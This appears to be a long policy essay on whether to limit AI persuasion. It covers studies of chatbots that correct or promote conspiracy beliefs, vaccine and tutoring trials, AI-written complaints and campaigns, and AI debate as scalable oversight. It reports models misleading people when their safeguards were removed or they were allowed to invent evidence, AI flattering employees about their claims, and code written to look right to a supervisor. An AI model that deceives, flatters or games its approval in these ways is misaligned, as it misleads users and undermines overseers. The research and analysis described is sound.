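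The critics are right if the attacker loses nothing by switching, because the limit then leaves 100 more parents put off. But in this example the limit helps on balance if the attacker loses more than about 3% of his effect by switching. This threshold is low because the health office reaches so few parents that a weaker reply makes little difference. If its reply reached all 4,000, the attacker would have to lose 12.5% of his effect before the limit helped. The argument that limits disarm defenders is therefore strongest for defenders with a large audience, such as a national health service that can text every parent.

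Doubling the reply's reach would help more than anything else in the table except a limit that weakens the attacker and exempts the office. Many defenders probably need a larger audience more than they need better arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues expect digital platforms to tighten their checks on who is using them, which would give defenders an advantage in reaching people, since a health office can pass such checks more easily than a network of fake accounts posing as parents.

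AI can also extend a defender's reach. If 1,000 worried parents write to the office, two staff members spending ten minutes on each reply can answer about 100 a day. A chatbot could answer all 1,000 the same morning. A limit that stopped it from trying to change a parent's mind would reduce both the office's reach and the quality of its replies.

The critics' argument applies mainly to broad limits, such as training a model never to take sides or removing its ability to persuade. A rule against inventing events or impersonating people doesn't hinder an honest health office. The refusals in use today don't prevent it from using AI to persuade either, since every model that Kowal and colleagues tested in 2025 would argue for harmless facts.

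### Vetted access for defenders

A developer could exempt defenders by checking who they are and giving them a version of the model without the limit. In the test, this lowers c and leaves s almost unchanged, as long as attackers can't get access to that version too. If the limit works by removing the ability to persuade, the developer would have to keep a second model that can still persuade for approved customers, and protect it from theft.

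Deciding who counts as a defender is harder. An exemption for public bodies could cover the Chinese police, whose staff might describe a smear campaign as a response to foreign lies. A developer would have to decide which governments to trust, and governments would press to be included. Exempting fact-checkers raises a similar problem, because political parties often accuse them of bias.

Vetting also takes time, and rumours spread quickly. A national health ministry could apply months in advance, but a village clinic or a volunteer group that translates health advice for refugees might not know about the scheme until it needed it. The developer could reduce this problem by approving organisations through a body they already belong to, such as a medical association, and by reviewing how they use the model instead of requiring a lot of paperwork first.

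### When a limit would still prevent much harm

Nobody has measured u or w for any group of misusers, so the values below are guesses.

| Who causes the harm | u | w | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Organised fraudsters | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| State operations | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

If states cause half of the harm, fraudsters 40% and casual misusers 10%, s is about 0.20 overall. If casual misusers cause half and states 10%, it is about 0.48. The quality of open models matters less than who causes the harm. In the first case, s would rise only to about 0.29 if every replacement were just 70% as persuasive as the original.

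A limit on commercial models would prevent a large share of the harm if most of it comes from people who give up easily. It would prevent more if misusers who switched to open models lost something besides persuasive skill, such as a reliable service in many languages. Extending the limit to the developers of open models would help against people who can't retrain a model, but it would need the cooperation of several countries, including China.

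Switching matters much less when the harm depends on a particular company's model. If a company gives its popular assistant a hidden political bias, it can't get the same influence from an open model that nobody uses. A rule against such bias could have a large s even if open models were as persuasive as commercial ones.

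## What teaching and health communication would lose

Premise 4 of the case for limits is that little of value is lost. That depends on how much each use relies on persuasive ability rather than on correct, clear information. A pupil who asks why the sky is blue mainly needs a good explanation. A smoker who already knows that cigarettes cause cancer gains little from hearing it again, and may need someone to persuade him to set a date to quit. Most uses in teaching and health need some information and some persuasion.

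### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI persuasion can do good. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who gave a rating of at least 50.

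Some participants then discussed the theory with the AI, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. The AI had each person's reasons and instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversations lasted three rounds and averaged 8.4 minutes.

Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The drop was about a fifth of people's initial belief. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by about 6 points. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, the effect had not shrunk. By contrast, AI's effect on British policy opinions shrank by more than half within a month.

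Most people still believed their conspiracy theory after discussing it with a chatbot, as psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They posted corrected data in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a drop in belief of about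 20% that lasts two months. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, although the exact figures from 2024 may change slightly.

### Which part of the conversation works

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why the conversation works by changing one feature of it at a time. Its first experiment had 1,290 participants.

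| Version of the conversation | Drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard one. The experiment could not reliably detect differences below about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects.

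The second row is a problem for anyone who wants models to inform people without persuading them. The AI told only to inform still gave facts and counterarguments, and people changed their minds about as much. Health educators would lose little from such an instruction, but it would also do little to reduce AI's influence.

In a second experiment, a single message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to about 100%. A health office that knows what worries a parent could therefore get much of the benefit from a letter.

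Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with AI also work when people think they are talking to a human, so people don't seem to change their minds out of deference to a machine. Much of what AI adds here is knowledge. A doctor with the same evidence might do as well, but no doctor knows the evidence on every theory a patient might bring up.

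### Talking people into conspiracy theories

AI can use the same method to spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) |
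|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. People also rated its arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against it. User ratings therefore don't help a developer keep the helpful persuasion and remove the rest.

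Unlike a limit that weakens all persuasion equally, the instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by 62% and the correcting effect by at most 15%, a loss that could be due to chance. If those figures held in ordinary use, s would be 0.62 and c at most 0.15, and the rule would be worthwhile unless the benefit of the corrections was more than four times the harm of the misleading persuasion. But a propagandist wouldn't give their own model that instruction, so a developer would have to build it in.

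The rule worked partly because the AI sometimes refused to argue for a theory, or argued against it after it started listing true facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less effective than before. It still misled some people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, which a fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time would miss.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a conspiracy theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. A capable model can therefore refuse to spread conspiracy theories and still be good at correcting them.

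In some ways, the AI also had more effect when it argued against a false theory than when it argued for one. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. When people wrote imaginary social media posts, arguments against a theory changed what they said they would share much more than arguments for it did. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But a real propagandist would not provide a correction, and because this one came straight after the deception, nobody knows whether beliefs that AI creates last as long as its corrections do.

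### Vaccine chatbots compared with leaflets

Chatbots' success with conspiracy theories doesn't mean that they are better than the materials health services already have. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. The parents either had children who were not vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or weren't sure whether their children were.

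One group of parents got no message, and another read government leaflets for at least three minutes. Two other groups talked for at least as long with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style for one group and in short, conversational messages for the other.

| Group | Rise in intention to vaccinate, compared with no message (standard deviations) |
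|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 0.53 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 |
| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 |

After 45 days, only the leaflet still had an effect (0.17 standard deviations). Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated. The comparison is less exact because more parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, but it provides no evidence that tailored conversation works better than a good leaflet.

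The trial does overstate how well a leaflet would work at home, where few parents would spend three minutes reading one. Sehgal and colleagues mention another American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised intentions more than a government brochure did, and parents spent much longer with the chatbot. If a chatbot's main advantage is that people keep reading, V depends partly on how many parents would otherwise ignore the leaflet.

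In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in China, with 2,671 parents of girls, to either two weeks with a vaccine chatbot or the usual health promotion. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the other group, a difference of about one parent in 19.

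Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group were vaccinated within the two weeks. *Digital tools to enhance adherence to cervical cancer prevention practices* describes the result as evidence of early scheduling, not of completed vaccination courses.

The parents' other answers suggest that the chatbot didn't work by persuading them through argument. Their willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine changed about as much in both groups. But parents who had the chatbot learned more about HPV, and 49% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. They asked the chatbot about side effects, eligibility, cost and appointments. Three-quarters of the parents were willing to vaccinate at the start, so many may just have needed answers. A chatbot that answered questions well but couldn't argue might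 keep most of this benefit.

Some successful chatbots don't use a language model to persuade. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, tested one with 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over. It asked whether they planned to get vaccinated, then showed a doctor's video that matched their answer or helped them choose a time and place. It answered their questions by matching keywords in a database. A year after the programme ended, 29.4% had receipts showing they had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of people who received standard videos. People had written the persuasive part in advance, so a limit on AI models wouldn't affect it.

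In a third trial, reported in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, about 68% of South Asians in Hong Kong who used a chatbot got a flu vaccination, compared with 2% of the control group. That gap is much larger than in any other trial described here, so the result would need repeating before a health service relied on it.

### Getting people to act on what they know

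Motivating people means getting them to act on something they may already accept, which can take different skills from explaining. In the petition experiments, for example, supplying information changed attitudes but gathered few signatures. The parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues also became more willing to vaccinate but did not vaccinate more often, perhaps because they still had to find time for an appointment.

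Quitting smoking depends more on motivation than most health decisions do, and a chatbot meant to help smokers quit would have to urge, encourage and remind them. There is little evidence yet on whether today's models are good at this. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 23 smokers that tested whether the service was practical and whether people liked it. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* (Liu, Calle and colleagues, 2025) also reports on feasibility, and notes that little is known about whether such chatbots help people quit.

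*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 16 studies of AI that converses with patients or adapts to them, and 15 reported a benefit. In one, AI-supported therapy for pain was at least roughly as good as standard therapy by telephone, and its value came largely from taking much less of the therapists' time. The AI used patients' feedback to decide how much contact each of them needed, which is different from arguing with them.

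People may still be better than AI at some kinds of motivation. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* describes a chatbot that encouraged young gay and bisexual men to take PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Fewer men booked appointments or started the medicine when the chatbot encouraged them than when their peers did.

### What tutors need

Tutoring seems to depend much less on persuasion. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class where they worked through problems together. Half used the tutor for the first topic and half for the second. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and reported feeling more motivated. The researchers had put worked solutions in the tutor's instructions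 so that it would explain them correctly.

Pupils can learn less when an AI simply gives them answers. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teachers' hints instead of the answer, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the version with hints raised them by 127%. But in a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the version with hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

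Neither tutor had to persuade anyone of an opinion. The tutor that gave hints had to keep pupils working when they would have preferred the answer, but a developer could preserve that ability while limiting political or commercial persuasion. Both trials covered only a few lessons, so they provide little evidence of what a tutor adds over a school year.

Some teaching is persuasion. Suppose a pupil is sure that heavy stones fall faster than light ones. A tutor asks her to imagine tying a light stone to a heavy one. By her theory, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. This contradiction gives her a reason to give up her belief. A model that set out both sides and left the choice to her would teach her less.

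### Whether a limit can spare explanation

If AI persuades people mainly by supplying relevant facts, making it less persuasive in general would also make it explain less. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the AI to leave out evidence and reasoning made the drop in belief about two-thirds smaller, but the evidence and reasoning are what a teacher or doctor would most want to keep.

Teaching and health communication may lose less if AI gives shorter answers. In *Just the Facts*, the brief version of the AI wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effectiveness. But it still wrote about 200 words a message, four times as many as AI wrote under the cap that removed its lead over debaters. Nobody has tested that cap in conversations about conspiracy theories or vaccines.

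Supporters of limits can reply that developers could remove only the extra persuasiveness that comes from special training and instructions. In the earlier British experiments, that increase often came with more false claims. Teachers and doctors would lose little from such a limit, because a tutor that invents facts is worse than a less convincing one.

The health trials support this reply. Costello and colleagues corrected conspiracy theories with GPT-4 models and GPT-5.2, without training them to persuade, and Sehgal and colleagues gave an ordinary GPT-4o only instructions. A ban on special persuasion training would have removed none of the benefits they measured, but it also wouldn't have stopped the standard GPT-4o from talking people into conspiracy theories.

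The reply is weaker when the extra persuasion doesn't come from false claims. For instance, training on successful conversations didn't make open-weight models less accurate. A service that helps people quit smoking might want such training, because its users need encouragement more than facts.

### How much each use would lose

The ranges for c below compare two limits on a model, an instruction to inform without urging and the removal of its ability to persuade. The ranges for conspiracy theories draw on *Just the Facts*, and the rest are guesses.

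| Use | Usual alternative | What AI adds (V) | c, inform without urging | c, ability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting conspiracy theories | General fact-checks | Large for the people it reaches | 0–0.3 | 0.65–1 |
| Vaccine advice | Leaflets, doctors | Little over a leaflet that people read, more if they wouldn't read one | 0–0.2 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Help with quitting smoking | Counsellors | Unknown | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–1 |
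| Tutoring | Teachers, textbooks | Possibly large | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.6 |

The size of the loss depends on how much value the AI adds as well as on c. If AI vaccine advice is worth £4 million a year more than leaflets, a limit that removes half of that value costs £2 million. If AI tutoring adds £50 million, a limit that removes a tenth of it costs £5 million. Damage to ordinary explanation could therefore matter more than damage to vaccine campaigns, even though campaigns rely more on persuasion.

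Premise 4 is probably false for a limit that removes the ability to persuade, because tutors and doctors need much of the same ability. The premise is much more plausible for a rule against false claims, which a good tutor or nurse would follow anyway. An instruction to inform without urging would also do little harm to most of these uses, but smokers who want a push to quit would lose a lot.

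## Who loses access to AI-written argument

Pupils and patients benefit when AI persuades them of something true, and other people benefit when it helps them persuade someone else, such as a bank, an employer or a voter. Honest advocates are people who argue openly and truthfully for a cause, a claim or their own interest. A limit on AI persuasion hurts them most when they can't hire a writer, a lawyer or campaign staff.

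Suppose a bank wrongly refuses to refund a cleaner for a payment she never made, and English is her second language. If AI models stop writing persuasive letters, the bank still has its lawyers, and a customer who can afford a solicitor can still hire one. That customer loses roughly the fee that AI would have saved, while the cleaner may lose the whole refund.

### Complaints to financial companies

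In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) tested whether AI help changes the outcome of such disputes. They analysed 1,134,512 complaints that people sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, between 2015 and 2024. Companies have to respond to these complaints. The researchers used a commercial detection tool to identify complaints that people had probably written with AI. The share it flagged rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024.

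Companies offered relief, such as a refund or a correction, for 49.3% of the AI-assisted complaints and 39.9% of the others. But people who use AI may differ in other ways that affect their chances. To account for this, the researchers predicted AI use from how many households in each complainant's area had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. With this method, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

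The method works only if those two facts don't affect relief in some other way. They did not predict relief before ChatGPT existed, which is reassuring. AI may also have drawn in people who would not otherwise have complained, and their cases may have been different.

Three experiments with 1,010 people avoid these problems. Participants acted as complaint handlers and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. ChatGPT had edited some complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, without changing the facts. The edits raised the ratings by about 0.3 points in two experiments and by 0.17 in the other, where the edited and original versions were equally long. Nobody paid out real money, though the participants in two of the experiments had worked in finance.

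It is less clear whether the extra relief was fair. If handlers misunderstand valid complaints because they are poorly written, AI help corrects an injustice. But handlers may also reward polished writing regardless of the complaint's merits. Shin and colleagues did not measure which complaints were valid. They suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts the same way, which would help people who write badly and don't use AI.

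A model that refused to write complaints would remove this benefit, but one instructed to inform without urging might preserve most of it, because the edits in the experiments mainly made the writing clearer.

The gain per complaint is modest. If relief meant a full refund of a £1,000 loss, a 6.9 percentage point rise in the chance of relief would be worth £69 on average. A solicitor would probably charge more than that for a letter, so AI also helps people who could afford a solicitor but wouldn't hire one to recover £1,000.

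### Who uses AI for formal letters

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text in US financial complaints by August 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%), but lower in less urban areas (10.9%) than in highly urban ones (18.2%). These figures describe places, so they can't show whether the people using AI were themselves less educated.

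Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer", partly because the people who used it seemed less likely to get relief without it. That is evidence about who uses AI, but it doesn't show that they gain more from it than others do.

In Britain, some workers use AI because they have no lawyer, and they would still have none if they lost access to AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘National disgrace’* (2026) cites a charity that links the growing backlog of employment cases partly to the end of legal aid for most kinds of claims, and to AI use by claimants who can't get legal advice.

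### The candidate who disliked AI

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". He had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people did not support. But he was running in a strongly Republican state, and he decided to use chatbots to text voters, which he called probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He saw them as another way to make people feel that someone was listening to them.

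Parsi lost to Riley Moore, who won 59.4% of the vote, according to Premium Times' *U.S. Lawmaker Who Made Christian Genocide Claim Against Nigeria Re-Elected to Congress* (2026). One result can't show whether the texts helped, and few voters reply to such texts. A limit would probably not have changed who won, but it would have left some voters without an answer from Parsi's campaign.

Chatbots do work that a small campaign might struggle to find staff for. The head of Convos, which supplies them, told KERA News that its chatbots reply within 30 seconds in any language. Deseret News (2026) suggests that AI may help candidates with small budgets reach more people. It notes that Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, used chatbots to organize volunteers when he ran against establishment opposition.

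Small campaigns are also easier to attack with AI. When Adrian Perkins sought re-election as mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2022, a rival group paid for an advertisement that used AI to put his face on an actor playing a schoolboy in trouble. He had too little money and too few staff to answer it, according to ABC News' *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns*. A limit on persuasive text would not have stopped that video, but today it could make it harder for a campaign like his to write a reply.

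### Developers' power to choose sides

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals that have stronger cases. Giving everyone the same model would address that only if it writes equally well for every side.

Suppose a town votes on a new bypass, and everyone there can use the same chatbot. The chatbot's developer has decided that the usual arguments against bypasses are misinformation, so the chatbot will argue for the road but not against it. If AI's 8.2-point lead over unprepared laypeople held here, the developer's decision would give the road's supporters that advantage in each conversation, even though both sides had equal access to the chatbot.

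Refusing to argue about politics at all would avoid this bias, but it would favour people who can pay human writers. The developer would also have to decide what counts as politics, since a letter about a hospital closure could be a patient's complaint or part of a campaign.

There seems to be no current public test of whether models refuse one political side more often than the other. Researchers could run one by asking models for the same kind of letter on each side of many issues, then having supporters of each side rate the results. Counting refusals alone would miss differences in quality. In the election experiments, for example, chatbots made more false claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates.

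Developers may also influence a contest through their models' answers about the candidates. Tom Steyer spent over $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third. Stocktonia reports on a case study that partly blames chatbots' unflattering answers about him. This is weak evidence of developer influence, since voters may have disliked him for other reasons and the chatbots may have been repeating what journalists had written.

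Competition limits this power, because someone whose chatbot refuses can try another. But many honest advocates who have one letter to write after work probably give up as easily as casual misusers do.

### Why richer users may gain more

Companies also use AI to write. Liang and colleagues found that AI accounted for up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, a larger share than in complaints. Well-funded campaigns can also buy AI tools that don't write text, which a limit on persuasive text would not restrict. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans who use simulated voters to test advertisements and predict reactions to the news.

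AI might even widen the gap between rich and poor candidates. Suppose it costs a candidate $3.60 to get a voter into a conversation and another $3.60 to pay a person to hold it, roughly the costs in the earlier comparison of chatbots and human persuaders. AI removes nearly all of the second cost.

| Candidate | Conversations without AI | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $720,000, paid staff | 100,000 | 200,000 |
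| $72,000, paid staff | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| $72,000, enough volunteers | 20,000 | 20,000 |

AI doubles the number of conversations a poor candidate with paid staff can have, but it does the same for a rich rival, who still has ten times as many. A poor candidate who relies on volunteers gains nothing, and the rich rival goes from having five times as many conversations to ten times as many. AI therefore helps a small campaign catch up only if the campaign uses AI more than its rivals do, or if the first few thousand conversations matter most, which is plausible for a candidate few voters have heard of.

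Advantages over other users also disappear once everybody has AI. If 100 people apply for one grant and all of them send better letters, 99 still go without. Complaints are different when a company pays every claim it recognises as valid, because one customer's refund doesn't take money from another. If the company has a fixed budget for refunds, better letters can't raise the total, but they may change who gets paid. Someone who used to write badly could gain at the expense of someone who always wrote well.

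Companies may also start to distrust polished complaints. Shin and colleagues' data ended in March 2024, when firms were unlikely to be checking for AI systematically, so the 6.9-point gain may already be smaller. The researchers point out that dismissing AI-written complaints would mostly hurt the customers who need the help.

### The cost to people who have to read it

According to an account quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI #156 Part 2*, Anna Bond, an employment lawyer at Lewis Silkin, used to receive grievances about as long as an email. Now they can run to about 30 pages, with much repetition, and she suspects AI. At two minutes a page, a complaint that used to take a few minutes to read can take an hour.

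AI-drafted grievances cause problems besides their length. In a survey of 200 personnel managers, described in Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints*, 52% called them harder to resolve. The managers can only guess which grievances involve AI, so they may notice the bad ones most. Lewis Silkin's *AI-assisted grievances are here* (2025) warns that AI often tells employees what they want to hear about their chances, which can discourage them from settling. In those cases, the flattery harms the employee as well as the employer.

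Employment tribunals hear British workers' legal claims against employers. In the year to March 2026, the number of claims rose by 39% and the backlog by 55%, to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Judges agreed that AI was probably behind more complex claims, according to minutes quoted in Irish Legal News' *Britain*.

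The tribunal backlog would probably have grown even without AI. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026) reports that tribunals also completed 12% fewer cases, and the charity cited by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the number of tribunal judges in England and Wales had fallen by nearly a fifth since 2022. But any delay that AI does add harms other honest advocates, including workers with simple, valid claims who have to wait longer for a hearing.

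Some requests are expensive to handle, however well they are written. Patrick McKenzie, whom Zvi quotes, calls the words that trigger this expense "magic words". His example is a customer who cites the US rule on errors in electronic payments, which he says costs the bank about $200. Applications for interim relief, which ask a tribunal to reinstate a dismissed worker or keep their wages coming, may be another example. Tribunals used to receive about 20 a year, and most offices now receive about 20 a month. Some applicants probably have weak cases, but others might not have learned of the procedure without AI.

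Zvi suggests that people who receive long complaints can have AI shorten them and then ask it about the details. That saves time, but the summary may omit the one serious allegation in a 30-page complaint. In The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025), a columnist thinks many AI-aided complaints are justified but worries that overwhelmed staff will let AI write the replies too.

The time it takes to read AI-written grievances offsets some of the benefit to writers, so it reduces V, the value of the helpful persuasion that AI adds. But this is a weak argument for a persuasion limit, because a less persuasive model could still write 30 pages and mention interim relief. An employer who wants shorter grievances can set a page limit.

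### Exempting private disputes

A developer could limit AI persuasion in mass campaigns but not in private disputes. A cleaner could still use the model to write to her bank, and a worker to write to his employer, but nobody could use it to persuade thousands of strangers about an election or a public issue.

This example uses invented figures. In one country, AI-written argument adds £60 million a year of value in private disputes, after subtracting readers' time, and £20 million in honest mass campaigns. It also does £10 million of harm through dishonest private claims and £50 million through dishonest mass campaigns. Each limit removes half the value of the uses it covers and prevents either a fifth or half of their harm, depending on how many misusers would switch to other models.

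| Limit | Share of covered harm prevented | Harm prevented (£m) | Value lost (£m) | Net (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All persuasion | 20% | 12 | 40 | −28 |
| All persuasion | 50% | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Mass campaigns only | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mass campaigns only | 50% | 25 | 10 | +15 |

Exempting private disputes improves the result in both cases, because they contain most of the value and little of the harm. If most misusers switch, the benefits of the narrower limit still only equal the losses.

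The limit would also be hard to enforce on letters. A developer can see that someone asked for one letter about a bypass, but not that they later sent it to 40,000 homes. It is easier to enforce on chatbot conversations, because the model writes every reply and the developer can count them. The limit would therefore restrict Parsi's texts more than a printed leaflet.

Candidates like him would still lose access, as would charities. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* lists nonprofits as well as political campaigns among the clients Convos has in mind. Groups with a shared private grievance would also have trouble. One tenant writing to a landlord about damp is in a private dispute, but 200 tenants asking the whole city for support are running a mass campaign. They would have to write their own appeal, even though the landlord can hire a public relations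 firm.

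## Debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them

The people who supervise AI may also need it to be persuasive. If developers come to rely on debates between AI systems for supervision, a limit that makes the systems worse at arguing could make them harder to supervise.

### Judging work one cannot check

Suppose an AI rewrites the 40,000 lines of software that set drug doses in a hospital's pumps, and an engineer has a day to approve the change. She can run tests, but she can't read all the code. If she approves software that only looks right, patients may get the wrong dose. If developers use approvals like hers to train the model, they also train it to write software that looks right, whether or not it is.

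Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explain in *AI safety via debate* when ordinary supervision stops working. People can show a model how to label a photograph, and although they can't show a robot how to do a backflip, they can tell whether it has done one. But they may be unable to judge the pump software, even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI could point out the flaw, but it might be wrong or lying, so the first AI needs a chance to answer. If the two keep answering each other, the result is a debate.

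### How the 2018 proposal works

Two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning. Developers would train them by having them debate each other many times, as they have trained programs to play Go.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but each debater had a reason to mention facts that hurt the other's case.

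They also give a mathematical example, shown here with small numbers. The judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,000, and can add and test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to count them all. The right answer is 168, but Alice says 169. She then has to split her total, and says there are 95 primes below 500 and 74 above. If the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong too, and Bob points to the 74. Alice splits that into 37 below 750 and 37 above, and Bob points to the upper range, which actually contains 36. After about ten splits, a single number is left, perhaps 989, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 989 is 23 × 43, and Alice loses. If she had said 168, Bob would have had no false part to attack.

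Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach. Let H be a judge who can check a simple claim quickly, and q the question. Alice wins a debate of two statements if she can make a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

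∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds a statement and a reply. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Without an opponent, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a proof short enough to check. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, because a winning honest strategy may exist without training ever finding it.

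Language models were too weak in 2018 to test the idea, according to Quanta Magazine. Irving and colleagues instead had two programs compete to sway an image classifier's guess about which digit a picture showed, by revealing one pixel at a time. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them.

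### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

In the first experiments with people, short written debates did not help judges much. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. More skilled experts made debate work better but consultancy work worse. However, these results came from human debaters, and GPT-4 was not yet good enough at debating to help judges.

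Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters successfully in the same kind of test. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story.

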